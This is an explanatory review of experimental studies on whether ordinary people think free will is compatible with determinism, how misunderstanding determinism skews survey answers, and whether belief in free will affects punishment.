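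Clark and colleagues ran seven studies, with mixed results. In one, 370 students read about scientists who concluded either that all human behaviour is the inevitable result of earlier causes or that it is not. Each student then answered one of three questions: whether it makes sense to hold people responsible in general, to blame a man who murdered his wife, or to praise a man who gave 90% of his salary to a children's cancer centre. Among those who read that behaviour is inevitable, 34% said yes to the general question, 42% to blame and 55% to praise. However, the share who said no was also slightly higher for blame (50%) than for the general question (47%), because fewer students said they didn't know. The murder case therefore made students more likely to give a definite answer, but it did not clearly make them more favourable to holding people responsible.

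Another study tested whether the order of two arguments matters. Some of the 356 students assumed that determinism is true and judged whether people could have free will. Others assumed that people have free will and judged whether determinism could be true. Clark and colleagues expected more compatibilist answers from the first group, because those students would need to preserve free will. They also expected the difference between the groups to be larger when the example was a robbery than when it was a man eating pasta.

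Order made no difference with the pasta but did with the robbery, though in the opposite direction. Leaving out those who didn't know, 22% of the students who had assumed determinism gave a compatibilist answer, compared with 42% of those who had assumed free will. Clark and colleagues suggest that people answer in whatever way seems likely to protect free will. But if this account fits either result, neither is much evidence for it. When they repeated the robbery version with 192 students, the difference fell to five percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

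A better test removed the reason for defending free will. The 162 students judged whether free will is possible in a deterministic world, then read that punishment is justified because it deters crime, whether or not anyone has free will. If they had defended free will only for the sake of responsibility, they should now have cared less about it. Clark and colleagues report a change in that direction, but it was only about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale and could have been due to chance.

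The last study asked 201 adults about apes and monkeys. They all read the same description of what these animals can do, but with different endings. One group read that if other primates have free will, then the free will that makes people responsible exists. The other group read that if other primates have free will, then the free will that makes people responsible does not really exist. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief that other primates have free will averaged 69 in the first group and 57 in the second. Clark and colleagues see this as bias in favour of human free will. But someone who is sure that humans are free, and who accepts the second statement, should validly conclude that other primates are not free. This reasoning less easily explains why the second group also thought that the description itself gave less support to free will in primates.

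### Takashi's murder

Inarimori, Haruki and Miyazono (2024), in *Folk Intuitions about Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, compared the wish to punish with misunderstandings of determinism. They recruited 1,219 people in Japan and analysed the answers of the 999 who had paid attention and answered coherently. Everyone read or watched a description of a deterministic universe and then learned that a man there, Takashi, poisons his wife to be with another woman. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether he killed her of his own free will and whether he was morally blameworthy. They also rated statements designed to detect bypassing, as well as "I want Takashi to be morally blamed" and "I want Takashi to be punished."

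People with a stronger retributive desire attributed more free will and more responsibility to Takashi. The researchers used a regression to estimate how strongly one score predicted another among people who were alike on the remaining measures. An increase of one standard deviation in retributive desire went with increases of 0.21 standard deviations in attributed free will and 0.59 in attributed responsibility. The same increase in bypassing went with decreases of 0.29 and 0.13. In a later summary, *Folk Intuitions about Free Will*, Inarimori adds that retributive desire predicted both judgments even when people made the bypassing mistake.

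This design shows an association but not a cause, because everyone read about the same murder and the researchers didn't try to make some participants more vengeful than others. People may have wanted to punish Takashi because they thought he acted freely, as the traditional view would predict, and Inarimori and colleagues say their results can't rule this out. The figure of 0.59 also needs caution, because wanting Takashi to be morally blamed is very close to thinking he is blameworthy. The figure for free will does not have this problem, and it is much smaller.

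Another result is awkward for the motivated account, on which people exaggerate free will to justify blame. Participants who accepted the bypassing statements rated Takashi about 3.4 on average for free will, which is below the midpoint, but over 5 for responsibility. On average they blamed him without judging him free, even though the account implies that they had a good reason to exaggerate his free will.

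### When wrongdoers seem less free

A recent preprint, *People Are Not Sure What Free Will is*, reports the opposite of the usual finding. Participants attributed less free will to people who acted immorally than to people who did something neutral, though they intended to punish the immoral ones slightly more. Intended punishment was only weakly correlated with attributions of free will and hardly correlated with general belief in free will. In contrast, *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* reports that people who believe more strongly in free will are more punitive.

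Even Monroe and Ysidron, who reject the motivated account, found that people attributed more free will to immoral agents, so the difference does not depend only on which side ran the study. The neutral stories used for comparison may explain it. A thief will seem freer than an administrator buying equipment as part of her duties, and perhaps less free than someone who can choose whatever she likes for lunch, even if people want to punish the thief equally in both comparisons.

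The immoral stories could matter in the same way. A man who robs a house because he is greedy seems to be doing what he wants, but if he is unemployed and desperate, readers may think poverty left him little choice. This fits Walsh's finding that people see unexpected acts as less free when the situation could explain them. If participants saw the wrongdoers as under pressure, that would also explain how they could attribute less free will to them and still want to punish them, since pressure can reduce someone's freedom without excusing him completely.

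Participants may also have understood the question in different ways. The preprint's participants gave unclear descriptions of free will in their own words, and their judgments about particular people agreed only loosely with their answers on a general questionnaire. Someone who thinks of free will as freedom from pressure may give a desperate thief a low rating, while someone who thinks of it as being responsible for one's actions will give him a high one. The average rating could then rise or fall depending on which meaning a story brings to mind.

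To test whether the wish to punish itself affects judgments of free will, researchers would have to change how bad the act is without changing the agent's options, motives or knowledge. For example, two clerks could each take an envelope containing two hundred dollars without knowing whose it is. The first clerk's envelope belongs to a wealthy owner who never misses it, while the second's holds a colleague's rent, and the colleague loses her home. If people said the second clerk acted more freely, a stronger desire or wider choice could not be the reason.

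## Whether people understand determinism when they are asked about it

Researchers who ask about deterministic stories assume their participants have determinism in mind when they answer. Suppose someone reads about the supercomputer, thinks that Jeremy Hall could still have stayed away from the bank, and calls him free for that reason. Her answer looks compatibilist, but she hasn't said that people could be free in a deterministic world, because she hasn't imagined one.

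A reader may fail to notice that the story is deterministic, notice it but not see what follows from it, or see what follows but forget it while answering. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, call this the *tracking problem*.

Researchers have usually checked only whether people noticed the description of determinism in the story, for example by asking whether it is true that everything in Universe A is completely caused by what happened before it. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis included this question in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, and only 6% of participants got it wrong. But the story was still on the page, so participants could find the answer by rereading it.

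### Intrusion and fatalism

*Intrusion* is the mistake of reading open possibilities back into a deterministic story. If determinism is true and the clerk takes the money ($A$), the past ($P$) and the laws of nature ($L$) entail that she does, or $\Box\,(P \wedge L \rightarrow A)$. Someone who makes the mistake believes instead that with the same past and the same laws, she might not have taken it:

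$$\Diamond\,(P \wedge L \wedge \neg A),$$

where $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that". This is the exact negation of the first formula. One of the statements that Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis use to test for intrusion is that people in Universe A could have decided differently with an identical past.

*Fatalism* is a stronger claim than determinism. A fatalist thinks that the clerk had to take the money whatever the past and the laws were like, which is written $\Box A$. One test statement is that John would have had to eat French fries even if the past had been different.

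A cruder version, *naive fatalism*, is the idea that certain things will happen no matter what we do. Andow and Cova (2015), in *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken*, illustrate it with a sick man whose fate is to recover. If naive fatalism is true, he will recover whether he sees a doctor or runs naked in the snow, but if determinism is true, he may recover only because he sees the doctor.

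Naive fatalism is close to bypassing, because both imply that people's decisions make no difference to what happens. Either mistake should make people attribute less free will, while intrusion should make them attribute more. So misunderstandings of determinism could produce both the incompatibilist and the compatibilist answers.

### A chance that Jeremy won't do it

Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues looked for intrusion in the two stories that natural compatibilists rely on most, the supercomputer and the universe that keeps starting over. They analysed the answers of 1,296 Americans, each of whom read one version. In some versions Jeremy robs a bank or saves a child, in others a robot does, and in others the story mentions no particular act. The researchers asked participants to suppose that what they had read was real, though two thirds thought it was impossible.

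Participants then used a slider marked from 0 to 100 to rate how likely it was that Jeremy would do something other than what the computer predicted, or the equivalent for their story. The correct answer is 0, but half of those who read about a particular act gave a higher number, as did about two thirds of those who read an abstract version. Participants who answered above 0 were much more likely to attribute free will than those who answered 0. The figures were 52% and 27% for particular acts, and 45% and 13% for the abstract versions.

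These percentages include the robots, which people rarely call free. Among participants who read about human beings and saw no chance of a different outcome, 39% attributed free will, compared with 76% of participants in the original supercomputer study.

The slider is a strict test, since even someone who left it at 2 counted as making the mistake. It may also have measured doubts about the computer, because people are used to forecasts that turn out wrong. Of those who read about a particular act, 77% thought the supercomputer story impossible, compared with 56% for the universe that starts over. Intrusion was also more common with the supercomputer.

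Compatibilists also object that people can say "he could have done otherwise" and be right even about a deterministic world. Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves explain the distinction behind this objection in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*. An agent has the *unconditional* ability to do otherwise if she could have acted differently with everything before her decision exactly the same. Determinism rules out this ability but not the *conditional* ability, which she has if she could have acted differently had something earlier, such as her desires, been different.

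A 2004 survey asked people what they mean when they look back on a hard decision and think "I could have chosen otherwise". Most (62%) said they meant that they could have chosen otherwise if something had been different, while 35% meant that they could have done so even if everything had been the same (the unconditional reading). But in later studies by Oisín Deery and his colleagues, most people felt that they had the unconditional ability and thought it inconsistent with determinism.

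Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues chose the slider question with this objection in mind. If a "chance" that Jeremy will do something else meant only that he would have done so if his past had been different, there would be a chance of almost anything in any world. The same would be true of the robot, yet people saw less of a chance that the robot would act differently. This is a good defence of the slider, but it is less convincing for some of the researchers' other statements, such as that Jeremy "has the ability to change his mind".

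Their own mediation analysis raises a more serious problem for the 39%. People attributed more free will to humans than to robots and also gave humans a higher chance of acting differently. The free will ratings accounted for the difference in perceived chance, but not the other way around. If this causal order is right, people first judge that Jeremy is free and then infer that he might have acted differently. Excluding everyone who saw a chance of his acting differently would then exclude many people *because* they had judged him free, which would make the remaining percentage too low.

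Someone who infers from "he is free" that "he might not do it, whatever the computer predicts" seems to think that a free act must leave an alternative open. That looks more like an incompatibilist concept of free will than a compatibilist one, even though their answer to the question about free will counts as compatibilist.

### How many people pass

Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis tested for bypassing and fatalism as well as intrusion. In two studies, 585 people read about either Universe A or a version of the supercomputer. Each person then rated four statements, all expressing the same one of the three mistakes. If agreeing with even one statement counts as a misunderstanding, 81% misunderstood determinism. Among those who read about Universe A, 98% of the people tested for bypassing made that mistake, compared with 95% for fatalism and 67% for intrusion.

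Agreeing with one statement out of four is a harsh standard for failure. The researchers also used a milder one, on which a person fails only if her average answer is on the wrong side of the midpoint. By that standard 70% failed overall, and the two stories differed:

| Mistake | Universe A | Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | 91% | 43% |
| Fatalism | 90% | 67% |
| Intrusion | 57% | 71% |

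Bypassing was much more common with Universe A, the story that originally drew incompatibilist answers, and intrusion was more common with the supercomputer story, which drew compatibilist ones. In these new samples, 50% said that a person in Universe A could have free will, and 76% said that Jeremy, in the supercomputer story, robbed the bank of his own free will. These different misunderstandings may explain part of the gap. Intrusion correlated strongly with attributions of free will in both stories (0.81 and 0.61).

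Fatalism, however, had no clear relation to attributions of free will in either story. This is odd, because people who believed that John would eat French fries whatever had happened beforehand should be reluctant to call him free. The reason may be that some of the statements measured fatalism poorly. One was that there is "no sense in which events could have unfolded differently". A careful reader who holds the past fixed, as the story requires, could agree with that without being a fatalist. Participants who read about Universe A agreed less with the statement that explicitly changes the past than with the other three. So the failure rates for fatalism are probably too high.

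The original percentages may not hold once the people who failed are excluded. Suppose that 76 of 100 people answered "free" and that 40 of the 100 did not follow the determinism. If all 40 answered "free", then only 36 of the other 60 did, which is 60%. If only 16 of the 40 answered "free", then all of the other 60 did, which is 100%. The true share among those who understood could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. If 60 people did not follow the determinism, the range for the other 40 is from 40% to 100%.

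In general, if $F$ of $n$ people answer "free" and $m$ of the $n$ misunderstood, the share $s$ among the rest satisfies

$$\frac{\max(0,\,F-m)}{n-m} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{\min(F,\,n-m)}{n-m}.$$

If 81 people in 100 failed, the original result is compatible with anywhere from 0% to 100% of the other 19 attributing free will. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis do not report how many of those who passed did so, so their study gives a reason to distrust the earlier majorities but no better figures to replace them.

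Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, in *Do People Understand Determinism?*, come closer to supplying them. They gave each of 556 people one of seven deterministic stories from earlier research and tested everyone for all three mistakes. They found that 69% made the bypassing mistake, 82% the fatalism mistake and 55% the intrusion mistake. The last figure may be slightly too high, because their table gives an intrusion rate of 56% for Universe A, while the data they posted online show 44%. A third of participants made all three mistakes, and only 16 made none.

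Sixteen people are too few to represent the public. But fatalism again made no clear difference to attributions of free will, so sorting participants by only the other two mistakes is more useful. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Mistakes | Free will | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bypassing nor intrusion | 4.16 | 5.39 |
| Bypassing but not intrusion | 2.69 | 3.61 |
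| Intrusion but not bypassing | 5.26 | 5.64 |
| Both | 5.31 | 5.38 |

The people in the first row had the best grasp of determinism, if we set aside the doubtful test for fatalism. Their answers were close to the midpoint on whether people in the story could act of their own free will, but well above it on whether those people could be morally responsible. These answers don't support the view that people are natural incompatibilists about responsibility, and they give little support to either side on free will. Cova found a similar difference when he kept only people who accepted that the agent had no chance of acting differently. We would expect this difference if many people blame without first judging that the act was free.

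These people may not be typical. They may be more reflective than others, or their existing views about freedom may have kept them from making the mistakes. The effect of each mistake may also vary between countries or with how researchers describe determinism. In Japan, Inarimori and colleagues found that intrusion had limited effects compared with other factors, while bypassing mattered a good deal.

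### "Free will no matter what"

Researchers can also test whether compatibilist answers are genuine by describing a world in which even compatibilists would deny that people are free. Anyone who still attributes free will in that world may not be paying attention to how the agent controls his act. *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions* (Feltz and Millan, 2015) uses fatalistic stories for this test. In one, a book contains everything that people will decide, and what it contains will happen regardless of their thoughts and desires. According to the book, John will kill his wife. He wants to marry his lover, so he decides to kill his wife, and he does.

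In five studies, people distinguished fatalism from determinism and attributed less freedom to agents whose actions were fated. Still, many called these agents free and responsible. Andow and Cova put the share at 30% to 50%, depending on the experiment. These participants also gave much stronger compatibilist answers about determinism than the others did. Feltz and Millan conclude that a substantial number of apparent compatibilists simply believe in "free will no matter what".

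Andow and Cova reply that a compatibilist can consistently call John free. In an example they borrow, Al turns the car left during a driving lesson, but his instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned it left if Al hadn't. Al could not have prevented the car from going left, yet he is the one who turned it. *Source compatibilists* think that this kind of control is enough for freedom, even without the ability to do otherwise. On their view, John may be free too, because he kills his wife for a reason of his own, even though the book guarantees that he will kill her.

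If participants see it this way, those who call John free should deny that the book bypasses his mind. Andow and Cova gave 89 people the book story and the story of Bill, who murders his family in Universe A. In response to the book story, 22.5% said that John was free and responsible and denied bypassing, while only 9% said that he was free and responsible but accepted bypassing.

Andow and Cova then wrote a story in which the book has magical powers and forces people to act against their will. John kills his wife, though "deep down" he did not want to. Of 86 people, five (5.8%) accepted that John's mind was bypassed and still held him free and responsible. Andow and Cova estimated that at most 14% held him free and responsible, whether or not they accepted bypassing.

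The new story shows that very few people attribute free will no matter what. But it changes more than bypassing, because John is now also a victim of compulsion. People excuse the clerk at gunpoint without appealing to fate, and they may have excused John for the same reason. A better test would be a story in which John wants to kill his wife and does so, but his desire does not help cause the killing.

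Even so, the reply is right on its main point that attributing free will to a fated agent doesn't prove confusion. People can do so because they think he is the source of his act. The survey in 20 countries found the same attitude to Martin, who could not have avoided killing his friend but decided to do it himself.

### Teaching determinism by video

If participants misunderstand determinism, researchers could try to explain it better. In 2024 another team made videos showing how things change in a deterministic world. They also reworded some of the test statements, for example to make clear whether the past was supposed to stay the same.

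The videos significantly reduced all three mistakes. People who watched them made fewer bypassing mistakes than readers of Universe A and fewer intrusion mistakes than readers of the supercomputer story. They also did better than both groups on the fatalism statement that mentioned the past. The videos seem to have helped most where each of the older stories was weak. But they came with a text adapted from the passage that Murray and Nahmias had written to prevent bypassing, so the text may explain some of the improvement.

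Ratings of free will also differed, averaging 3.16 for Universe A and 4.33 for the supercomputer, with the video in between. Ratings of moral responsibility followed the same pattern, averaging 3.88 for Universe A and 4.85 for the supercomputer. We would expect this pattern if bypassing lowered the ratings for Universe A and intrusion raised them for the supercomputer. A mediation analysis supported that explanation, but one result was puzzling. People who made fewer fatalism mistakes tended to give *lower* ratings of free will, although understanding that nothing is fated ought to make people more willing to call an agent free.

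The video is probably the best way so far to find out what people think about determinism once they understand it. It is less clear whether the video shows what they thought before watching it. Telling people that their desires still matter in a deterministic world corrects a mistake, but it also removes a reason they may have had for finding determinism threatening.

### Knobe and Murray on what the mistakes mean

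Joshua Knobe (2025) thinks that researchers who keep improving their stories may be removing what they ought to study. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, he compares them to pollsters studying attitudes to abortion. Suppose some participants say that abortion sends the soul of the fetus to hell. Even if the pollsters think this is badly wrong, they shouldn't change their questions until people stop saying it, because it is what those people believe. Likewise, if people say that nobody's actions would depend on their values in a deterministic universe, that may be their real view of determinism.

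Knobe's best evidence is that people give the extreme answers only about some cases. They deny that a human being's actions would depend on her beliefs and values in a deterministic universe, but they accept that a computer's output would depend on its data and code. They also accept that someone in such a universe could give in to a craving for ice cream, but not that she could resist it. If people had just misread "completely caused", we would expect the same mistakes about computers and about giving in. Knobe infers that people hold the extreme incompatibilist view that determinism would destroy ordinary human agency as well as moral responsibility.

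Samuel Murray, who ran the comprehension studies with Nadelhoffer and Dykhuis, replied in the comments a few days later that people's answers are inconsistent as well as extreme. (He is not the Dylan Murray who wrote with Nahmias.) Many participants agree that Jeremy will rob the bank no matter what and that it makes no sense to say he made his own choice to rob it. They also agree that there was at least a slight chance he could have chosen not to, even with the same past and laws. In Murray's version of the abortion example, someone says both that abortion violates the fetus's right to life and that it doesn't kill anything, and the natural conclusion is that she doesn't know what she is talking about.

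In the study of seven stories, 46% of participants combined intrusion with at least one of the other mistakes. Murray concludes that people who haven't studied philosophy have no concept of determinism. If that is right, there is no ordinary view of whether determinism is compatible with free will, just as there is no ordinary view of nuclear fission.

One objection is that people can have a concept and still make mistakes with it. A patient who thinks she has arthritis in her stomach is wrong about arthritis, but she has the concept. Murray and colleagues reply that she belongs to a community that has long used the word successfully for the disease. But determinism has always worried mostly academics, and nobody can see whether a world is deterministic, so people could hardly have picked up the concept from conversation or experience.

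Knobe accepted that people give inconsistent answers, but said that this was his own view. He thinks people have both an incompatibilist intuition and a compatibilist one. In his view, philosophers start with the same conflict and spend decades trying to resolve it, while most other people aren't bothered by it.

Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, extends this idea to other philosophical problems. When a sample splits about evenly between "free" and "not free", as it did with Bill in the 20-country survey, Knobe suggests that most individuals feel drawn to both answers and pick one because the survey makes them choose. The split therefore need not mean that there are two kinds of people.

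Knobe's most detailed evidence comes from law. In one example, a town bans making music at home after midnight within 50 feet of another person, and a woman comes home late and sings almost inaudibly to herself. She has broken the rule as written without defeating its purpose. In a study by Flanagan and colleagues, each participant judged four cases in which a rule's wording and its purpose supported different verdicts. Most people followed the wording in some cases and the purpose in others, so they did not divide neatly into two groups. In another experiment, people relied more on the wording when they could win money by matching someone else's answer. Knobe takes this to suggest that one process produces people's intuitions and another determines which answer they give.

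As Knobe says, this evidence is indirect and inconclusive. A person who follows the wording in one case and the purpose in another may have had only one intuition each time. The even split about Bill shows even less, because different people gave the different answers. Someone who had both intuitions about the same case would be better evidence. Thompson, in *Studying Free Will and Moral Responsibility Over Zoom*, describes such a participant, who doubted that a murderer in a determined universe had free will but also wanted to maintain that he was free and to hold him accountable. A survey with two possible answers would not have recorded her hesitation.

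Knobe's conflict also differs slightly from the one Murray found. Someone can be torn about whether a determined murderer is free while being clear that the murderer could not have acted differently given the past and the laws of nature. Murray's participants contradicted themselves about that second point, which concerns what determinism *is*. To explain their answers, Knobe would need to add that people keep returning to their ordinary picture of human beings as undetermined while they think about the story, as the robot study suggests they do.

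If Knobe is right, the ordinary concept of free will partly supports step (2) of the four-step argument and partly supports its denial, and reporting only the majority answer in a survey hides this. If Murray is right, people's answers to deterministic stories don't support either side. Their concept of free will could still conflict with determinism, for instance by requiring the unconditional ability to do otherwise, but researchers would have to show this without asking people about determinism.

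### What could settle the disagreement

Neither Knobe nor Murray proposed a test to decide between their views, and Murray granted that inconsistent answers alone don't prove that people lack a concept. But the two views lead to different expectations. If people lack the concept of determinism, they should have trouble with it whatever the story is about. If the trouble comes from how they think about human agency, they should do well when the story has no people in it. The answers about computers, the lower rate of intrusion for robots and Rose and Nichols's results on earthquakes all favour Knobe here.

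That evidence isn't decisive, because people know how computers work and could answer correctly without thinking about determinism. Researchers could ask about something less familiar, such as where a leaf lands in a deterministic universe and in one where chance plays a part. People who grasp determinism should say that only the leaf in the universe with chance could have landed elsewhere from exactly the same starting point. If they get this right but go wrong about John's lunch, it would be hard to argue that they lack a concept of determinism.

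The contradictions might also arise because some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. In the study of seven stories, agreeing was the mistaken answer for every test statement, so these people would have made all three mistakes without holding any of the views. To rule this out, researchers could reverse half of the statements and put them to the same people again a few weeks later. If people really have two conflicting intuitions, both should still appear despite the new wording and the delay, whereas answers given without a concept to guide them should change with the wording.

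Researchers could also teach people determinism and then ask them to rate separately how strongly the agent seems free and how strongly he seems unfree. If participants no longer contradicted themselves about determinism but still gave high ratings to both, Murray could be right about people who have never studied the subject, and Knobe about what people think once they have. The average ratings from the video study can't show whether individual people are torn, since the same averages could come from two groups with opposite views who are each quite sure.

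## Whether belief in free will affects punishment

Researchers can test step (1) of the four-step argument without mentioning determinism, which people may have trouble thinking about. People differ in how strongly they believe that humans have free will. If punishment depends on this belief, those who hold it weakly should punish less. Greene and Cohen's prediction that neuroscience will weaken support for deserved punishment relies on a version of this idea.

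One way to test the idea is to measure people's general belief in free will and their attitudes to punishment, and see whether the two are correlated. A correlation could mean that the belief makes people more punitive, that the wish to punish strengthens the belief, as Clark and colleagues argue, or that something else, such as religion, affects both.

The other way is to give some participants, chosen at random, a text that argues against free will. Because the choice is random, religion can't explain a difference in how much the two groups punish. But the difference shows that belief affects punishment only if the text weakened belief in free will and didn't reduce punishment in some other way. For example, a text about the brain might reduce punishment by persuading readers that criminals are ill. Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, which psychologists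 call a *demand effect*.

### Five years or ten

Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) used both designs in *Free Will and Punishment*. In the first of their four studies, people with weaker belief in free will had less retributive attitudes to punishing criminals, but did not differ in their support for punishment as a means to good consequences. Greene and Cohen's theory predicts this, since on their view only deserved punishment requires free will.

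In the second study, an experiment, some students read a passage from Francis Crick's book *The Astonishing Hypothesis* that rejects free will, and others read something unrelated. All of them then read about a man who beat another man to death, and recommended a prison sentence for him. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Minimizing Belief in Free Will May Lessen Support for Criminal Punishment*, those who had read the Crick passage recommended about five years, and the others about ten.

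In the third study, the articles described brain research without mentioning free will, and readers again recommended about half the prison time, as one of the researchers reports in Scientific American. Leaving out free will makes the study's purpose harder for participants to guess, but it's also less certain that a change in their belief in free will led them to recommend shorter sentences.

The fourth study followed students through a university term. *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes* reports that students recommended a shorter sentence after an introductory course in cognitive neuroscience than before it, while geography students' recommendations did not change. The students had presumably chosen their own courses, and a neuroscience course teaches much besides doubts about free will.

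Halving the prison sentence for a killing is a surprisingly large effect for a short passage. In the larger experiments by Monroe and colleagues, statements against free will had no reliable effect on blame or punishment.

### The same passage and cheating

Shariff and colleagues took the Crick passage from a 2008 paper by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler, which tested whether people cheat more when they doubt free will. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, 2020) describes the two original experiments. In the first, 30 people read either the passage or another part of the same book, and then did mental arithmetic on a computer. The researchers told them that a glitch would make the answers appear unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read the passage against free will cheated more often ($d = 0.88$). In the second,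 people who had read statements in favour of determinism took more money for their test answers than the other groups did.

Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat these results. The Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 psychology studies, found no effect on belief or cheating. *Many Labs 5* repeated the experiment with 621 people, some of whom got a text that was easier to understand and a better questionnaire. The differences were close to zero for both belief ($d = 0.064$) and cheating ($d = 0.076$). Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran five studies with 162 to 982 participants each and call their efforts "largely unsuccessful".

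Someone who doubts free will could become more lenient without becoming less honest, so results about cheating may not apply to punishment. But the replications also suggest that reading such a passage hardly changes what people believe about free will. If so, it is difficult to see how a change in that belief could have halved the sentences.

### What 145 experiments found

A 2022 meta-analysis combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, to examine whether researchers can weaken belief in free will and what happens when they do. On average, the texts, statements and videos lowered belief by 0.29 standard deviations. The drop was 0.51 in published experiments and 0.23 in unpublished ones. A text alone, such as the Crick passage, lowered belief by only 0.18. Combining a text with statements produced a difference of 0.79, but the comparison group in all of those experiments had read material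 in favour of free will, which tends to make the difference larger. The effect also seems to fade quickly. It was 0.38 when researchers measured belief straight away and 0.21 when they measured it after another task.

These materials also made people less likely to think that the mind is separate from the body and more likely to believe in fate. This makes any effect on punishment harder to interpret. A reader who becomes a fatalist may be more lenient even if her concept of free will is compatible with determinism.

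Only nine of the experiments measured punishment. The texts reduced it by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.36 to an increase of 0.07. Smaller experiments tended to find larger effects. One likely reason is selective publication, since a small experiment produces a statistically significant result only if the effect it happens to find is large. A common way to correct for this is to fit a straight line to the results:

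$$g_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,SE_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is the effect in experiment $i$, $SE_i$ is its standard error, which is larger in smaller experiments, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the effect we would expect in an experiment so large that its standard error was zero. A second version uses the square of the standard error instead, and both gave a corrected effect on punishment of 0.00.

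That figure is less exact than it looks, because a line fitted to nine points is not very reliable and the researchers entered zero whenever the correction reversed the direction of the effect. The data do not show that the texts reduce punishment, but a small reduction remains possible.

If weaker belief makes people more lenient, punishment should have fallen most in the experiments that weakened belief. It fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the five experiments that reported a significant change in belief, and by 0.18 in the four that did not. With so few experiments, the difference between these figures means little, but they provide no evidence that the change in belief reduced punishment.

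### Whether readers change their minds

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, looked at what happens afterwards. Their paper is a registered report, meaning the journal agreed to publish it before knowing the results. In the first two experiments, people who had read a text against free will still believed in free will less than others the next day, and in the second they still did a week later.

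In the third experiment, the researchers kept participants from connecting the later questionnaire with the session in which they had read the text, and the lasting effect disappeared. Participants in the first two experiments may therefore have remembered what the researchers seemed to want and answered accordingly. Or returning to the same study may have reminded them of the arguments and revived a genuine doubt. Either way, reading one short text does not seem to have a lasting effect on people's opinions about free will outside the study.

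This limits what we can learn from the experiments about Greene and Cohen's prediction, which concerns a public that has really given up libertarian free will. It also casts some doubt on the effects on punishment. A student who reads that nobody has free will and is then asked to sentence a killer can probably guess what the researchers are looking for.

The same doubt applies to two recent experiments on forgiveness, described in Rationale's *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed*. In the first, 260 people wrote about a time they had hurt someone, and in the second, 262 people wrote about a time someone had hurt them. Those who then read arguments against free will were more forgiving, and in the second experiment they felt less hatred, but they still said the wrongdoer was responsible and at fault. If this is right, doubts about free will may soften people's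 feelings towards wrongdoers without changing their judgments of responsibility. But in at least the first experiment, the comparison group had read that people do have free will, which may have made them harsher.

### Forty-four countries

Surveys avoid the problem of weak texts because they measure beliefs people already have. For *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, Aaron Walton, Kelly Kirkland and Brock Bastian surveyed 8,917 people. Participants read ten stories about minor offences, such as keeping too much change or denting a parked car and driving away. After each story, they rated from 1 to 7 how much the person deserved punishment.

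Within each country, people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger gave ratings 0.11 points higher. The importance of religion made more difference, at 0.18 points per standard deviation. The figure of 0.11 already allows for age, gender, religion and political outlook, so politics and religion, at least as the survey measured them, can't explain the whole connection. Allowing for political outlook matters because conservatives tend to believe in free will more than liberals do, as The Psychologist notes, and the socially conservative participants in this survey were also more punitive. Something unmeasured may still explain the connection, such as a strict upbringing that teaches children both that they could have behaved better and that bad behaviour deserves punishment.

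Comparisons between countries are less trustworthy. Countries with stronger average belief in free will were more punitive, but people in different countries used the rating scales slightly differently, so their averages may not be comparable. An earlier version of the paper, *Free Will Belief Predicts Individual and Societal Punitiveness Across 44 Countries*, reported that countries with stronger belief also showed more support for the death penalty. In the published version, this link is not statistically significant.

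### Britain, Norway and Sweden

Solum, Stephenson and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment*, compared Britain, Norway and Sweden, which have different penal traditions. British courts treat punishment itself as one of the aims of sentencing. Norwegian prisons focus on rehabilitation, and Swedish policy has historically treated crime more as the result of personal and social causes than as a blameworthy choice. The 328 participants read about a healthcare worker who murders an elderly man in his care after an argument over a card game.

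People who believed more strongly in free will wanted a more severe punishment. National averages on the free will scale ranged from about 21 to 24, and a score ten points higher was associated with a punishment 0.4 points more severe on a scale from 1 to 7. Solum and colleagues also asked what should happen to the murderer after he completed a 100% effective rehabilitation programme. The odds of choosing the maximum punishment over immediate release were about a quarter higher for each extra point on the free will scale. Since he would no longer be dangerous, participants who chose the maximum punishment probably thought that he deserved to suffer, although some may have wanted to deter other people.

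The British participants recommended the most severe punishments and the Norwegians the least severe. The British also believed in free will more strongly than the Norwegians. National penal systems could produce this pattern even if belief in free will had no effect on the punishments people recommend. Someone who grows up hearing judges tell offenders that they chose to do wrong, and seeing those offenders get long sentences, may come to believe in free will and accept long sentences.

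Sweden doesn't fit this explanation well. Swedish participants believed in free will about as strongly as the British and cared no more about treating offenders or understanding why they commit crimes. Solum and colleagues suggest that recent fears about gang violence may have influenced Swedish opinion more than the country's penal philosophy. That is plausible, but a survey of about a hundred people in each of three countries can't separate the effects of penal systems, crime and politics.

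The order of the questions raises another difficulty. Participants answered the questions about free will last, so that these would not influence the punishments they chose. They had therefore just read about a murder and decided how severely to punish it. If the motivated account is correct, those who most wanted to punish the murderer had a reason to report a stronger belief in free will.

### Judges

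In *Professional judges' disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment*, Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues tested 87 professional judges, because students and survey participants don't sentence offenders. Reading texts against free will weakened the judges' belief in it but did not affect the sentences they recommended.

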